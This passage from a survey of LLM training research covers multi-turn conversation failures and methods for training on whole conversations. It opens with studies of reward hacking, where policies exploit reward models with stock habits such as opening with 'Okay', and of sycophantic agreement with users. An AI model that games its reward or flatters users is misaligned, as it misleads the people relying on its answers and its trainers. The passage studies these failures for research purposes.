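The judges put in as much effort after training as before. They used all three minutes on the questions both times, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness, the models became more accurate and their remaining errors misled people far less often, so the flawed reward was probably the cause. The experiments covered only small models and two kinds of task, and judges with more time or expert help might have caught more of the errors.

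The results show the risk of using approval both to train a model and to test it. OpenAI had trained the model partly to win users' approval, and then used an A/B test to measure whether users liked it. A good result could have meant that the model was more helpful or that it was better at winning approval.

### Penalties that change during training

One response is to watch for exploits and penalize them as they appear. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (October 2026) first showed that the old problem persists in a recent model. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to reply as a clinical counselor, using a reward model based on psychologists' preferences, and separately to write short stories. In both cases the reward kept rising, while scores on an outside benchmark rose and then fell. By the end, about 60% of the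 counselor's replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Replies also got longer.

The Dynalize method adds a second language model that reads a sample of 32 replies every five training steps. It looks for undesirable habits in the replies that training is reinforcing, and can write one new penalty each time. A third model checks every reply against the current list of penalties, and the reply loses 0.5 points of reward for each listed habit it shows. Penalties that no longer apply to any reply drop off the list.

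| Training | Counseling, best score | Counseling, final score | Stories, best score | Stories, final score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The researchers then tried two other remedies for the counseling model. In the first, the policy talked with a simulated patient, and its reward was the average over up to four replies. The reward model now received the policy's earlier messages, so it could have given a repeated habit a lower score. The benchmark score still rose and fell much as before, and the policy used some of the same tricks, such as packing several questions into one.

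In the second, they retrained the reward model on about 15,000 new pairs that contrasted good replies with replies showing the known habits. The policy exploited the new reward model too, mostly in different ways. On ordinary test pairs, the old and new reward models had been almost equally accurate, at 78.5% and 78.6%. Accuracy on such pairs is a poor guide to how a reward model will hold up once a policy is trained against it. Evolving penalties worked better in both settings, but they can only target a habit after it has appeared, and they depend on a language model to detect it.

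### How newer models score

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested 14 models, the newest of which were Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though developers have since released stronger ones. The test contains 3,298 messages written to draw out unwarranted agreement, for example through flattery, hostility or an appeal to authority. The models gave unwarranted agreement in 0.18% to 47.88% of their responses, with Claude models near the bottom of the range. Modern training can therefore nearly eliminate this kind of sycophancy on a single message, but not every developer has done so. Because the test deliberately provokes sycophancy, the rates don't measure how often it happens in ordinary use.

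The models gave in most often to users who seemed least willing to hear disagreement, at an average rate of 34.2%, compared with 14.0% for users who seemed open to it.

The study also supports OpenAI's suspicion about memory. When the researchers placed a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message, all 14 models became more sycophantic, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else had little effect.

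Replacing human raters with a model judge can bring the same bias back. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for supportiveness penalized replies that "challenge the user's position". For each of 20 values that seemed likely to cause trouble, the researchers trained a small Llama model with GRPO on criteria that either promoted or discouraged the value. Promoting the value produced more unwarranted agreement than discouraging it in all 20 cases, with average rates of 39.9% and 36.9%. For 20 values chosen at random, promoting the value produced more unwarranted agreement in some cases and less in others.

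## The Lost in Conversation experiments on requests spread over several turns

The sycophancy tests put everything a model needs into one message, but users often spread a request over several. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can handle such requests. The paper's first version (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) cites a study in which annotators who had to reproduce complete instructions through a chat window gave the whole instruction only 34% of the time.

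### The same facts, delivered three ways

The 2025 version illustrates the method with a grade-school math problem. Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he needs 60 for a fight with his sister. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. The researchers gave each model the facts of such a problem in three ways:

1. In full. One message contains the original problem.
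2. In pieces. The user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready. Each later message adds one fact: he is going to fight his sister, he makes 20 an hour, he wants 60, and some of them melt.
3. Joined. One message lists all the pieces as bullet points.

A model that answers before it learns about the melting will probably say three hours, and then has to drop that answer when the last fact arrives. The joined prompt is a control, because models would do badly on it too if splitting and rewording the problem had made it harder to understand.

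The researchers split about 600 instructions this way, roughly 100 for each of six tasks. Four tasks have answers that are either right or wrong: writing a Python function, querying a database, calling software tools and solving math problems. In the other two, the model writes a caption for a table or a summary of about twenty documents, and gets a score from 0 to 100.

On the right-or-wrong tasks, GPT-4o-mini played the user. It had every piece of the request and revealed the one that best fitted the conversation, so a model that asked a question could get an answer. The researchers did not tell the tested model that details were missing. The conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the user had nothing left to reveal. In these conversations, a model got credit for its best attempt, while the single-message settings allowed only one, so the scoring favored the conversations.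 When the researchers inspected 200 simulated conversations, they found errors that affected the outcome in about 2% of them.

They ran 15 models ten times on each instruction in each setting, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations.

### Average score, aptitude and unreliability

Ten runs of the same instruction can turn out differently, because models generate text partly at random. If S₁ to S₁₀ are the scores of the ten runs, then

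average score P = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S₁₀) / 10

aptitude A = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability U = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

The researchers calculated aptitude and unreliability for each instruction, then averaged each measure over all instructions. Aptitude is a model's score on its good runs, and unreliability is the difference between its scores on good and bad runs. Suppose a model averages 60 on ten problems. It might solve six of them every time and the other four never, which gives an aptitude of 60 and an unreliability of 0. Or it might solve nine of them in six or seven runs out of ten and never solve the last one, in which case its aptitude and unreliability are both 90.

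Every model did worse on every task when the facts came in pieces. These are the average scores of GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models in the experiment:

| Task | In full | Joined | In pieces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Tool calls | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Math problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Table captions | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
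| Summaries | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

The 15 models lost an average of 39% of their full-prompt score. Laban and colleagues also summarize the result as a fall from 90 points to 65, which is a smaller relative loss. In their detailed results, the averages over all models and tasks are lower, about 66 and 40, because captions and summaries score low even with the full instruction. The 90 and 65 are closer to the strongest models' scores on the right-or-wrong tasks, where GPT-4.1 averaged 94 and 63.

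With the joined prompt, models kept 95% of their full-prompt scores. This figure is high partly because, before the experiment, the researchers discarded any instruction whose joined version scored less than 80% as well as the original, which made a large loss from rewording very unlikely. But the joined prompt and the conversation contain the same pieces, and the difference in scores between those two settings is still large.

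Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. A model's good and bad runs of the same instruction differed by about 50 points on average. Laban and colleagues conclude that models mostly lose reliability rather than ability. The measures make this conclusion look stronger than it is. On a right-or-wrong task, a model that succeeds in two to eight of its ten runs has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. If a model goes from ten successes to three, its unreliability rises from 0 to 100 but its aptitude stays at 100. The results do show that models can still solve most of these problems some of the time.

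The two reasoning models in the experiment, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much performance as the others. Their replies were a third longer on average than those of the other models. Laban and colleagues suspect that longer replies contain more assumptions, which the model may later confuse with things the user said.

### Answering too early

On four of the six tasks, models nearly always attempted an answer in their first reply. On the programming and math tasks, the timing varied enough to compare. Conversations in which the model first attempted an answer in the opening fifth scored 30.9 on average, compared with 64.4 when the first attempt came in the last fifth. This is a correlation, and some problems may both prompt early answers and be harder to solve. But the snowball problem shows how an early answer could do harm, because the model then has to identify the assumption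 behind its "three hours", which is that nothing melts.

Other results suggest that models keep relying on their first drafts. Correct final programs were 27% longer when the model received the instruction over several turns than when it received it all at once. In the summary task, the user provided documents in batches, and the model updated its summary after each one. By the eighth turn, 20% of its citations were to the newest batch and 13% to the first, but only 8% each to the second and third.

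Telling GPT-4o what to expect helped only slightly. The researchers added a sentence to its system prompt saying that the user might leave things out and that the model could ask for clarification. Its average score on the right-or-wrong tasks rose from 59.1 to 60.2.

### When the loss shrinks

Because revealing one small fact at a time may seem an unfair test, Laban and colleagues split each of 31 complex instructions into anything from two to eight pieces. GPT-4o's unreliability was 19 with the whole instruction in one message, 49 with two pieces and 71 with eight. The largest single increase came with the second message, so even a short exchange made the model much less reliable.

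Making the model less random doesn't solve the problem either. Developers control randomness with a setting called temperature, which was 1 in the main experiment. When GPT-4o received the full instruction at once, lowering the temperature to 0 cut its unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8. In conversations, its unreliability was still 29.7 with both the model and the simulated user at 0. Output can still vary at that setting, and a one-token difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

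Reminders helped more. When the user repeated all the earlier facts along with each new one, GPT-4o's average on the right-or-wrong tasks rose from 59.1 to 65.3. It rose to 76.6 when the user instead waited until the end, said that the earlier answers were wrong and listed every fact again. That was still well below the 90.9 that GPT-4o scored on the joined prompt alone. People rarely know which of their messages will be the last, so this second remedy is hard to use. Laban and colleagues advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to start a new one with all their requirements in a single message.

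The 2025 version also includes a task that showed no loss. The user gave GPT-4o a German document two sentences at a time, and the model translated everything it had received so far. It scored 40.9 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, compared with 35.9 when it had the whole document at once. A new sentence leaves the earlier translation mostly unchanged, whereas a new fact about melting snowballs changes the entire answer. Laban and Hayashi expect losses mainly on tasks of the second kind, and a conversation made up of separate questions would not reveal the problem.

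### Missing facts or misused facts?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute that the models have lost any ability. They argue that training for helpfulness often penalizes evasive replies, which makes an early guess a sensible strategy. The model guesses what an average user would want, but the actual user wants something else. A larger model would only get better at predicting the average user, because the conversation doesn't contain the details needed to identify what this user wants.

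Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment on the four right-or-wrong tasks, with the pieces in a logical order. GPT-5.2, which was released well after the original experiment, averaged 48.5 when the facts came in pieces. They give its full-prompt average as 92.7, but the four task scores they report average about 91, so the drop was more than 40 points either way.

Missing details can explain a wrong guess in the middle of a conversation, but not a wrong answer at the end. By then the user has supplied every fact, and models do well when they get the same facts together. Liu and colleagues tested a remedy in which another model, the "mediator", rewrote the conversation as one complete request. This raised GPT-5.2's average by 24 points, to 72.6. The mediator worked from the same conversation, plus general rules that a model had derived from a few examples of failed conversations and successful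 prompts. One rule was to collect the numbers and details from the user's messages and ignore the model's replies. Rewriting could not have produced this gain if the conversation had lacked the necessary facts.

A memory system that stored the facts and retrieved them later raised GPT-4o-mini's average only from 53.6 to 56.5, while the mediator raised it to 73.9. Liu and colleagues accept that the model usually has the facts but fails to work out how the user wants them applied. The evidence supports this narrower claim better than their argument about missing information.

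Their criticism of the simulated user also has some merit. The simulated user does not correct the model's wrong assumptions, whereas a person who read that Jay needs three hours might object at once that snowballs melt. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), which uses the same kind of simulation to study document retrieval, includes a prompt telling GPT-4o-mini to play an "inherently lazy" user who reveals at most one new fact per message. Laban and colleagues think their simulation instead makes the task too easy, since the simulated user eventually supplies every detail, while real users may forget one or give up. Both problems could be real, and simulations alone can't show which matters more.

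### The model's own earlier replies

If the model's earlier replies contain wrong guesses, removing those replies from the prompt should help. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*. They took finished conversations, replaced every earlier model reply with the word "Acknowledged", left the user's messages unchanged, and had the model write its last reply again.

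They first measured how much spreading the facts over several turns lowered scores, using Laban and colleagues' instructions but scoring only the last reply. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score fell by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5, 0.193 for GPT-4o, 0.211 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.224 for Qwen3-14B. Blanking the earlier replies raised the average score by only 0.027, about a seventh of the average loss.

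That small gain is the net result of large effects in both directions. Blanking raised scores for tool calls by 0.223 and lowered them for programming by 0.133, perhaps because a half-finished program is useful to build on. It lowered the average score of DeepSeek V3.2 and raised those of the other four models. On tasks graded as right or wrong, it turned 51% of the failures into successes and 15% of the successes into failures.

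Li and colleagues also blanked one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64% of them, at least one of these edits improved the result. Some of the improvements are probably luck, since they tried several edits per conversation and the results did not always repeat. In a check on 40 of Qwen3-14B's conversations, the edited versions still showed an average gain of 0.085 over new runs that left the reply in place.

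So a model's own words cause some of the drop in scores, but not most of it. After the blanking, the prompt contains little more than the user's messages, and the scores are still far below those for the full instruction. The last message may also contribute, because it often contains only a minor detail, and a model could respond to that detail instead of the whole request.

Conversations between patients and doctors suggest another reason for decline. For *ThReadMed-QA*, Munnangi and Savage (2026) collected threads from a Reddit forum where people ask verified medical professionals for advice. They gave five models the patients' questions in order, and GPT-4o graded each answer against the professional's. GPT-5 scored 75.2 on the first question and 59.0 on the third. When they replaced GPT-5's earlier answers with the professionals', its score on the third question was even lower, at 50.0.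 Three of the five models did significantly worse with this change, and only Claude Haiku 4.5 did significantly better.

Munnangi and Savage conclude that follow-up questions are mostly harder, so a falling score over a real conversation isn't enough to show that a model has got lost. This doesn't contradict Laban and colleagues' result, because they kept the task the same and changed only how they gave the model the facts.

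### Users who change their minds

The simulated users in the original experiment only add facts. Real users also revise facts they gave earlier, and the model then has to stop using the old version even though it is still in the conversation.

Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, built conversations in which the user's request changes by working backward from existing tests. The last message completes the original task, so the test's answer and checking program still apply. Earlier messages contain details that the user later changes, or a related task that the user finishes first. Each conversation has two new facts, two revisions and two changes of task.

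| Model | Math, in full | Math, evolving | Software repair, in full | Software repair, evolving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.0 | 80.5 | 86.0 | 80.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 | 82.0 | 86.0 | 84.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 | 78.5 | 76.0 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.0 | 82.0 | 72.0 | 0.0 |

The losses on math are striking because the problems are at grade-school level. On software repair, several models lost little or nothing. GPT-5.1's zero, which two other models shared, reflects the test's limit of 100 tool calls per turn. GPT-5.1 easily used these up, mostly on searching through the code. With only 50 software tasks, differences of a few points are also uncertain.

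Conversation length alone explains little of the loss. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with conversations of the same length in which the user gave the whole request at the start and then only confirmed that nothing had changed. The average score was 0.734, close to the 0.778 for a single message, but it was 0.469 when the user revised or withdrew requirements. This control does not separate the effect of revising facts from the effect of spreading them over several turns, because the first message already contained everything.

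Across eight recent models, the share of tasks solved completely fell by 34 to 45 percentage points in the conversations with the most outdated information. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 59% to 18%. Zhang and colleagues then gave the models a correct list of the user's current requirements. With the old requirements still in view, this raised the average score in one set of conversations from 0.367 to 0.549, which is far short of the single-message score.

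Even a change that the user rejects can do harm. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, tested this on 414 of the original right-or-wrong tasks. In one example, the user is buying four bags, suggests two instead, and then either accepts or rejects the suggestion. The correct total is $150 if they accept and $300 if they reject. The averages for eight models were:

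| How the model received the task | Correct |
| --- | --- |
| In full, one message | 91.7% |
| In pieces | 55.4% |
| In pieces, with clarifications that change nothing | 51.0% |
| In pieces, with a change that the user accepts | 49.9% |
| In pieces, with a change that the user rejects | 47.4% |

Most of the loss comes from splitting the request over several turns, and the rejected suggestion adds another eight points to the loss. Even within a single message, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 84.2% when the user proposed a change and immediately rejected it. Chen and colleagues found that the new errors often contained the rejected or outdated detail, as if mentioning a detail made it a requirement.

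Their results also show where recent models have improved. The first figure in each pair is for the full request and the second for the same request in pieces, with no changes:

| Task | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Python functions | 97 → 88 | 96 → 93 | 98 → 95 |
| Math problems | 95 → 65 | 95 → 77 | 98 → 56 |
| Tool calls | 95 → 51 | 87 → 41 | 94 → 38 |
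| Database queries | 94 → 42 | 94 → 43 | 93 → 36 |

GPT-4.1 had lost 24 points on Python functions in the original experiment, so programming has become much more robust. Chen and colleagues suggest that progress in conversational coding may be the reason. The database figures need some caution because five of the eight models, including a much smaller open one, scored 42% or 43% on queries given in pieces. Such similar scores from models of different strength suggest that something in the questions or the scoring limits the results.

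*TurnFlow* (2026) describes the same pattern in even newer models. It tested nine, including Kimi K3, on 490 scenarios and reports that models can give helpful replies along the way but fail to reconcile all the requirements in the final decision.

### Is single-turn training the cause?

These experiments do not show that fine-tuning on single replies causes the loss, because they take finished models and vary how the facts arrive. Showing this would require training one copy of a model with feedback on single replies and another with feedback on whole conversations, then giving both the same test.

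Comparing the models in the original experiment cannot replace such a test, but it does rule out a lack of multi-turn training data as the full explanation. DeepSeek-R1's fine-tuning examples contained almost no multi-turn conversations, and it kept 61% of its full-prompt score. Llama 3.1 8B kept 62.5%, although Meta had trained it on multi-turn comparisons. But Meta's annotators compared one reply at a time, so we would also expect similar results if judging single replies were the problem.

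Models' tendency to answer instead of asking questions fits that suspicion. Laban and Hayashi cite research by Shaikh and colleagues on conversation logs, in which people were 15 times more likely than models to ask follow-up questions. Training based on comparing single replies can undervalue such questions. Liu and colleagues blame this kind of training for early guesses, but they did not test a model before and after it. Pretraining could contribute too, since math problems on the internet usually state all their facts before the solution.

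The model's failure to ask questions would also explain only part of the loss. In these experiments the user keeps supplying facts even if the model never asks for any, and the model still has to combine them and discard its earlier assumptions. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that further training can teach much of this, using a model's own single-message answers as the guide. Its success would not show whether human feedback caused the weakness or merely failed to fix it, because a model could need the same training in either case.

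## How CollabLLM and later methods train on whole conversations

Since 2024, several groups have trained models on how conversations turn out, and some have compared this directly with training on single replies. Researchers at Stanford, Microsoft and Georgia Tech published one such method, CollabLLM, in 2025.

### A better reply and a worse conversation

Suppose a parent asks for the bear story. The model could guess that the child is four and write the story, or it could first ask the child's age. A labeler who sees only these two replies might score the story 0.7 and the question 0.4 (all the numbers in this example are invented).

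If the model guesses, its first story suits the child half the time. When it doesn't, the parent explains the problem and gets a suitable story in half of those cases. Over the whole conversation, guessing therefore succeeds 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75% of the time. Asking first succeeds 95% of the time, but there is a penalty of 0.1 for delaying the parent.

| Reply | Labeler's score | Value of the whole conversation |
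| --- | --- | --- |
| Guess | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| Question | 0.4 | 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85 |

Training on the labeler's scores makes the model more likely to guess, while training on the value of the conversation makes it more likely to ask. But asking isn't always better. A guess that is right with probability p is worth p + (1 − p)/2, which is 0.85 when p is 0.7. When p is higher, asking wastes the parent's time, so the model also has to estimate how likely its guess is to be right.

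### How CollabLLM scores a reply

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, score a reply by the conversations that could follow it. If h is the conversation so far, m the reply, f a possible continuation and g the user's goal, then

multiturn-aware reward of m = average over f of R(h, m, f | g)

R = task score − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity

The task score compares the final result with a known solution. The second term lowers the reward according to how much text the user has to read and write. With λ = 0.0005, the setting for programming and math, a thousand tokens subtract 0.5. For the third term, a language model rates how well the assistant engages the user, from 0 to 1.

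Collecting continuations from people during training would cost too much, so GPT-4o-mini plays the user. This user simulator sees the goal, such as the finished article the user has in mind, but the assistant does not. The simulator's instructions are to start with vague requests, make little effort and sometimes get things wrong, for example by typing 2099 for 2009. By default, each simulation runs at most two exchanges past the reply, a limit called the look-ahead window. The reward is the average over three simulations.

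Wu and colleagues trained four versions of Llama 3.1 8B with this reward. They first had GPT-4o write several replies at each turn of a simulated conversation, ranked the replies by reward, and continued the conversation from the best one. One version was trained by supervised fine-tuning on the top-ranked replies, and another by DPO on pairs of higher- and lower-ranked replies. The other two were trained further, starting from these two, one with PPO and one with online DPO, using new simulations to score the model's own replies.

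One programming example in the CollabLLM paper closely resembles the bear story. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into tokens but leaves out several details. One reply gives code that also removes common words, which the user never requested, and the other asks about the details. When each reply was scored on its own, a helpfulness judge preferred the code, and a task score gave both replies zero because the code was wrong and the clarifying question contained no code. The multiturn-aware reward strongly favored the clarifying question, especially with a window of two or three exchanges.

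### Results with simulated and real users

The main tests also used GPT-4o-mini to simulate the user. The document score is the BLEU overlap with the simulated user's target article, and the other columns give the percentage of problems solved.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Documents | Programming | Math |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 32.2 | 9.3 | 11.0 |
| Original, prompted to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0 | 12.5 |
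| Supervised fine-tuning | 35.2 | 11.7 | 13.5 |
| PPO | 38.5 | 14.0 | 13.0 |
| Offline DPO | 36.4 | 12.3 | 15.5 |
| Online DPO | 36.8 | 13.0 | 16.5 |

These gains are modest in absolute terms. On the 200 math problems, online DPO solved about 11 more than the original model and still failed most of them. A prompt alone produced more than half of online DPO's gain on documents and about a quarter of its gain on math.

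Interactivity improved the most. On document tasks, a judge model scored it at 46 out of 100 for the original model and 92 after online DPO. This mostly shows that training raised a score that was part of the reward. As with ChatGPT's thumbs ratings, a policy could learn to seem engaging without being more useful.

Wu and colleagues got better evidence from a study in which 201 crowd workers wrote a blog post, story or personal statement with one of three unnamed assistants: the original model, the prompted one or CollabLLM. Compared with the original model, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%. People also spent 15.6% less time with CollabLLM than with the prompted model, which often asked unnecessary questions. One participant complained that CollabLLM, too, asked for information they had already given.

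The study's design suited a model that asks questions. Participants wrote notes about their document beforehand, but they were told to share the notes gradually and had to complete at least eight exchanges. People who could put everything in one message might have gained less.

### Judging replies by what comes later

A developer can also keep ordinary preference training but change how labelers, or models in their place, choose the preferred response. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) used factual search queries that annotators had answered differently, and treated each answer as what one user wanted. Simulated users replied to each clarifying question, and the model then answered each user.

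The preferred reply in each comparison is the one that gets the most users the answer they wanted. Suppose three people ask when the football season starts, and each means a different sport. A direct answer satisfies one of them. If asking which sport they mean leads to correct answers for two, the question is preferred. In a tie, the direct answer is preferred, to discourage needless questions.

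To test these labels, Zhang and colleagues used DPO to train models on the same candidate questions, ranked in different ways. Llama 3 8B scored 36.5 for matching users' expected answers when simulated outcomes determined the ranking, and 30.9 when a reward model trained on ordinary single-turn comparisons did. Two other models showed gaps of about 4.5 points. This is direct evidence that single-turn preferences are worse than simulated outcomes at identifying useful questions, at least for short factual queries.

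The size of the benefit from asking is less certain, because the simulated user knew the answer it was looking for and could give hints that a real person who didn't know the answer could not. Zhang and colleagues threw out messages that contained the answer itself, but this would not catch subtler hints. Even on queries with only one meaning, Llama 2 7B scored 38.3 when it asked questions first and 25.4 when it answered directly. The researchers take this as a sign that questions help in general, but hints could also explain some of the gap.

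Shani and colleagues, who had argued for comparing whole conversations, tested the idea on simulated lessons in which the teacher does not know how the student prefers to learn. A judge model compared pairs of finished lessons. To credit individual replies, the researchers trained a second network to predict, at any point in a lesson, the chance that the lesson would beat another generated by the current policy. If the teacher asks about the student's preferences and the predicted chance rises from 50% to 65%, that question gets an advantage of 0.15, ignoring the KL penalty.

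In comparisons of finished lessons, their best method beat single-turn RLHF 72% of the time with a 770-million-parameter model and 95% of the time with a 3-billion-parameter one. The judge for the single-turn version was told to consider how each reply would affect the rest of the lesson, but evidently could not predict this well enough. Google's Gemini Ultra both supplied the training preferences and judged the finished lessons, so the results show how well the models learned Gemini's preferences rather than people's.

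### Rewards for holding back

When a user gives the facts in pieces, rewarding only correct answers gives the model no incentive to wait for the rest. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, added a reward for abstaining. They used GRPO to train models on math and programming problems split into pieces, keeping the model's own earlier replies in the conversation. In nine of ten conversations, the user eventually supplies everything, and a correct final answer earns a reward of 1. In the rest, the user stops early, and the final reply earns 1 only if it contains the word "Abstain".

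Early in training, long conversations rarely end in a correct answer, so the model has little to learn from. Training therefore starts with complete problems, then uses problems split into two pieces, and gradually increases the number of pieces to five. It moves to the next level when the average reward reaches 80% of the model's reward on complete problems.

Qwen3 8B's accuracy on problems split across several messages, averaged over four tasks, rose from 50.6% to 60.6%. As a share of its score when the same pieces were joined in one message, this was a rise from 62.6% to 75.1%. When facts were missing, the model recognized this 73.4% of the time, up from 33.5%.

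The results depend heavily on how often training withholds facts, as these figures for Qwen3 1.7B show:

| Training conversations with facts withheld | Score in pieces, as a share of the joined score | Missing facts recognized |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 58.8% | 23.0% |
| None | 64.3% | 17.4% |
| 10% | 71.9% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 62.6% | 72.8% |
| 50% | 27.4% | 92.8% |

Training without a reward for abstaining made the model less likely to recognize missing facts. When half of the training conversations were missing facts, the model tended to abstain whether or not it had enough information. Writing "Abstain" is much easier than solving a problem, and in that setting it earns the full reward half the time.

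### Learning from its own single-message answers

Abstaining doesn't tell the user what is missing. The method in *Found in Conversation* first fine-tunes a model on conversations in which the assistant waits or asks for a specific missing fact, and answers only at the end. These final answers are correct answers that the model itself gave to the joined version of the problem.

Fine-tuning alone makes the model wait too often. In the second stage, the original model acts as a teacher and receives all the facts in one message. The model in training, the student, receives them over several turns and writes its own replies. In the problem about Jay's snowballs, the teacher would give "five hours" a high probability, while a student that had already said "three hours" might not. At each token of the final answer, training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. The student's earlier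 replies affect its final answer, but this stage does not train them directly.

These are the results for grade-school math, in percent correct:

| Model | Joined, before training | In pieces, before training | In pieces, after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.2 | 39.2 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5 | 44.7 | 71.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.0 | 58.9 | 78.7 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 82.2 | 54.4 | 77.1 |
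| Phi-4 14B | 89.4 | 61.2 | 82.4 |

After training, the models' scores on problems given in pieces were 92% to 100% of their original scores on the joined versions. However, the smallest model's score on joined problems fell from 60.2 to 52.6, while the larger ones lost at most 4.4 points. Using an ordinary stronger model as the teacher did not help. When Llama 3.1 8B taught Llama 3.2 3B, the smaller model's score on problems in pieces fell from 39.2 to 30.7, presumably because the teacher has the same weakness.

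The second stage of training worked better when the student model wrote the earlier replies itself. For Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning alone raised the score from 44.7 to 55.6. Adding the second stage raised it to 60.0 with prewritten earlier replies and to 71.7 with the student's own.

On math, this method and abstention rewards work about equally well, although the headline figures make this method look far better. With Qwen2.5 7B, Li and colleagues used abstention rewards to raise accuracy on problems given in pieces from 59.8% to 79.2%, and *Found in Conversation* reports a similar rise, from 58.9% to 78.7%. Li and colleagues' headline figure of 75.1% is an average that includes database queries and tool calls, which they did not train on. The models in *Found in Conversation* also did well on those tasks, but only after further fine-tuning on 45 to 201 examples of each.

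### Repeating a failed answer

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, tested how single-turn training affects a model's behavior in conversation, which none of the experiments above shows. They compared models before and after single-turn reinforcement learning with automatic rewards, telling each model to try again whenever it got a problem wrong. The table shows the share of each model's answers that were new rather than repeats. DAPO and Dr. GRPO are variants of GRPO.

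| Model size and training | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32B, DAPO | 78.0% | 65.7% |
| 7B, PPO | 57.6% | 51.7% |
| 1.5B, Dr. GRPO | 38.0% | 15.4% |
| 0.5B, GRPO | 34.0% | 24.3% |

The researchers also trained their own model this way. In about 70% of the cases where it failed five times in a row, it gave the same wrong answer each time.

Reinforcement learning concentrates probability on a few answers, which helps on the first attempt but makes a second attempt more likely to repeat the first. Suppose a model gives three answers with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Two independent attempts match with probability 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. If training changes the probabilities to 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, they match with probability of about 0.82. A model could avoid this repetition by taking its failed attempt into account, but single-turn training never gives it a failed attempt to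 respond to.

Liu and colleagues gave the model up to five attempts per problem during training, replying "Try Again" after each wrong answer. They gave less reward for correct answers that came later and penalized repeated answers. After this training, Qwen2.5 3B solved 88.5% of math problems within five attempts, compared with 79.7% after single-turn training on the same data. Its first attempts did not get worse.

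Single-turn reinforcement learning can therefore cause a weakness in conversation. But the evidence comes mostly from small models trained with automatic rewards on fully specified problems, so it doesn't establish that human judgments of single replies make models answer too early when a request is incomplete.

### Can simulated users stand in for people?

All the results on clarifying and waiting come from simulated users, except for CollabLLM's study with crowd workers. A policy may learn what works on one simulator rather than on people. CollabLLM used GPT-4o-mini as the user in both training and the main tests, so those tests would not reveal this problem. Zhang and colleagues used one model as the user in training and another in the tests, partly to guard against it.

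The user in *Found in Conversation* is also unusually cooperative and never changes goals or corrects an earlier fact. In a small additional test where the user stated false values and later corrected them, the trained Llama 3.1 8B did about as well as it did with the cooperative user.

Developers with a working product could learn from real conversations instead. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (Jiang, Samanta and colleagues, 2025) proposes releasing a model, recording its conversations and their outcomes, retraining it and releasing it again. In a successful conversation, the reply that achieves the success gets the full value of the outcome, and each earlier reply gets 10% less than the one after it. If the fourth reply closes a deal worth 1, it gets 1 and the first reply gets 0.9³, or about 0.73. A reward model learns to predict these values, and ordinary single-turn GRPO trains the policy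 on its predictions.

This method did best in five of six negotiation games. In one, it scored 0.70, compared with 0.58 for training that treated each turn separately, but in another the scores were 0.55 and 0.54. A language model still played the other negotiator and produced the recorded conversations, so the method has not yet been shown to work with people. It also needs an outcome to record, which the company chooses. In the price negotiation, the model played the seller and was rewarded for a higher sale price, while the buyer wanted a lower one.

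Having people compare whole conversations would avoid some of these problems but takes much more of their time. In *MUSIC*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead used a model to produce 31,000 pairs of conversations that differ over several turns, not just in the last reply. In the worse conversation of each pair, the model answered slightly altered requests. Using a reward model trained with these pairs to select replies led to better conversations, as judged by Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had also generated the pairs.

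### Credit and cost

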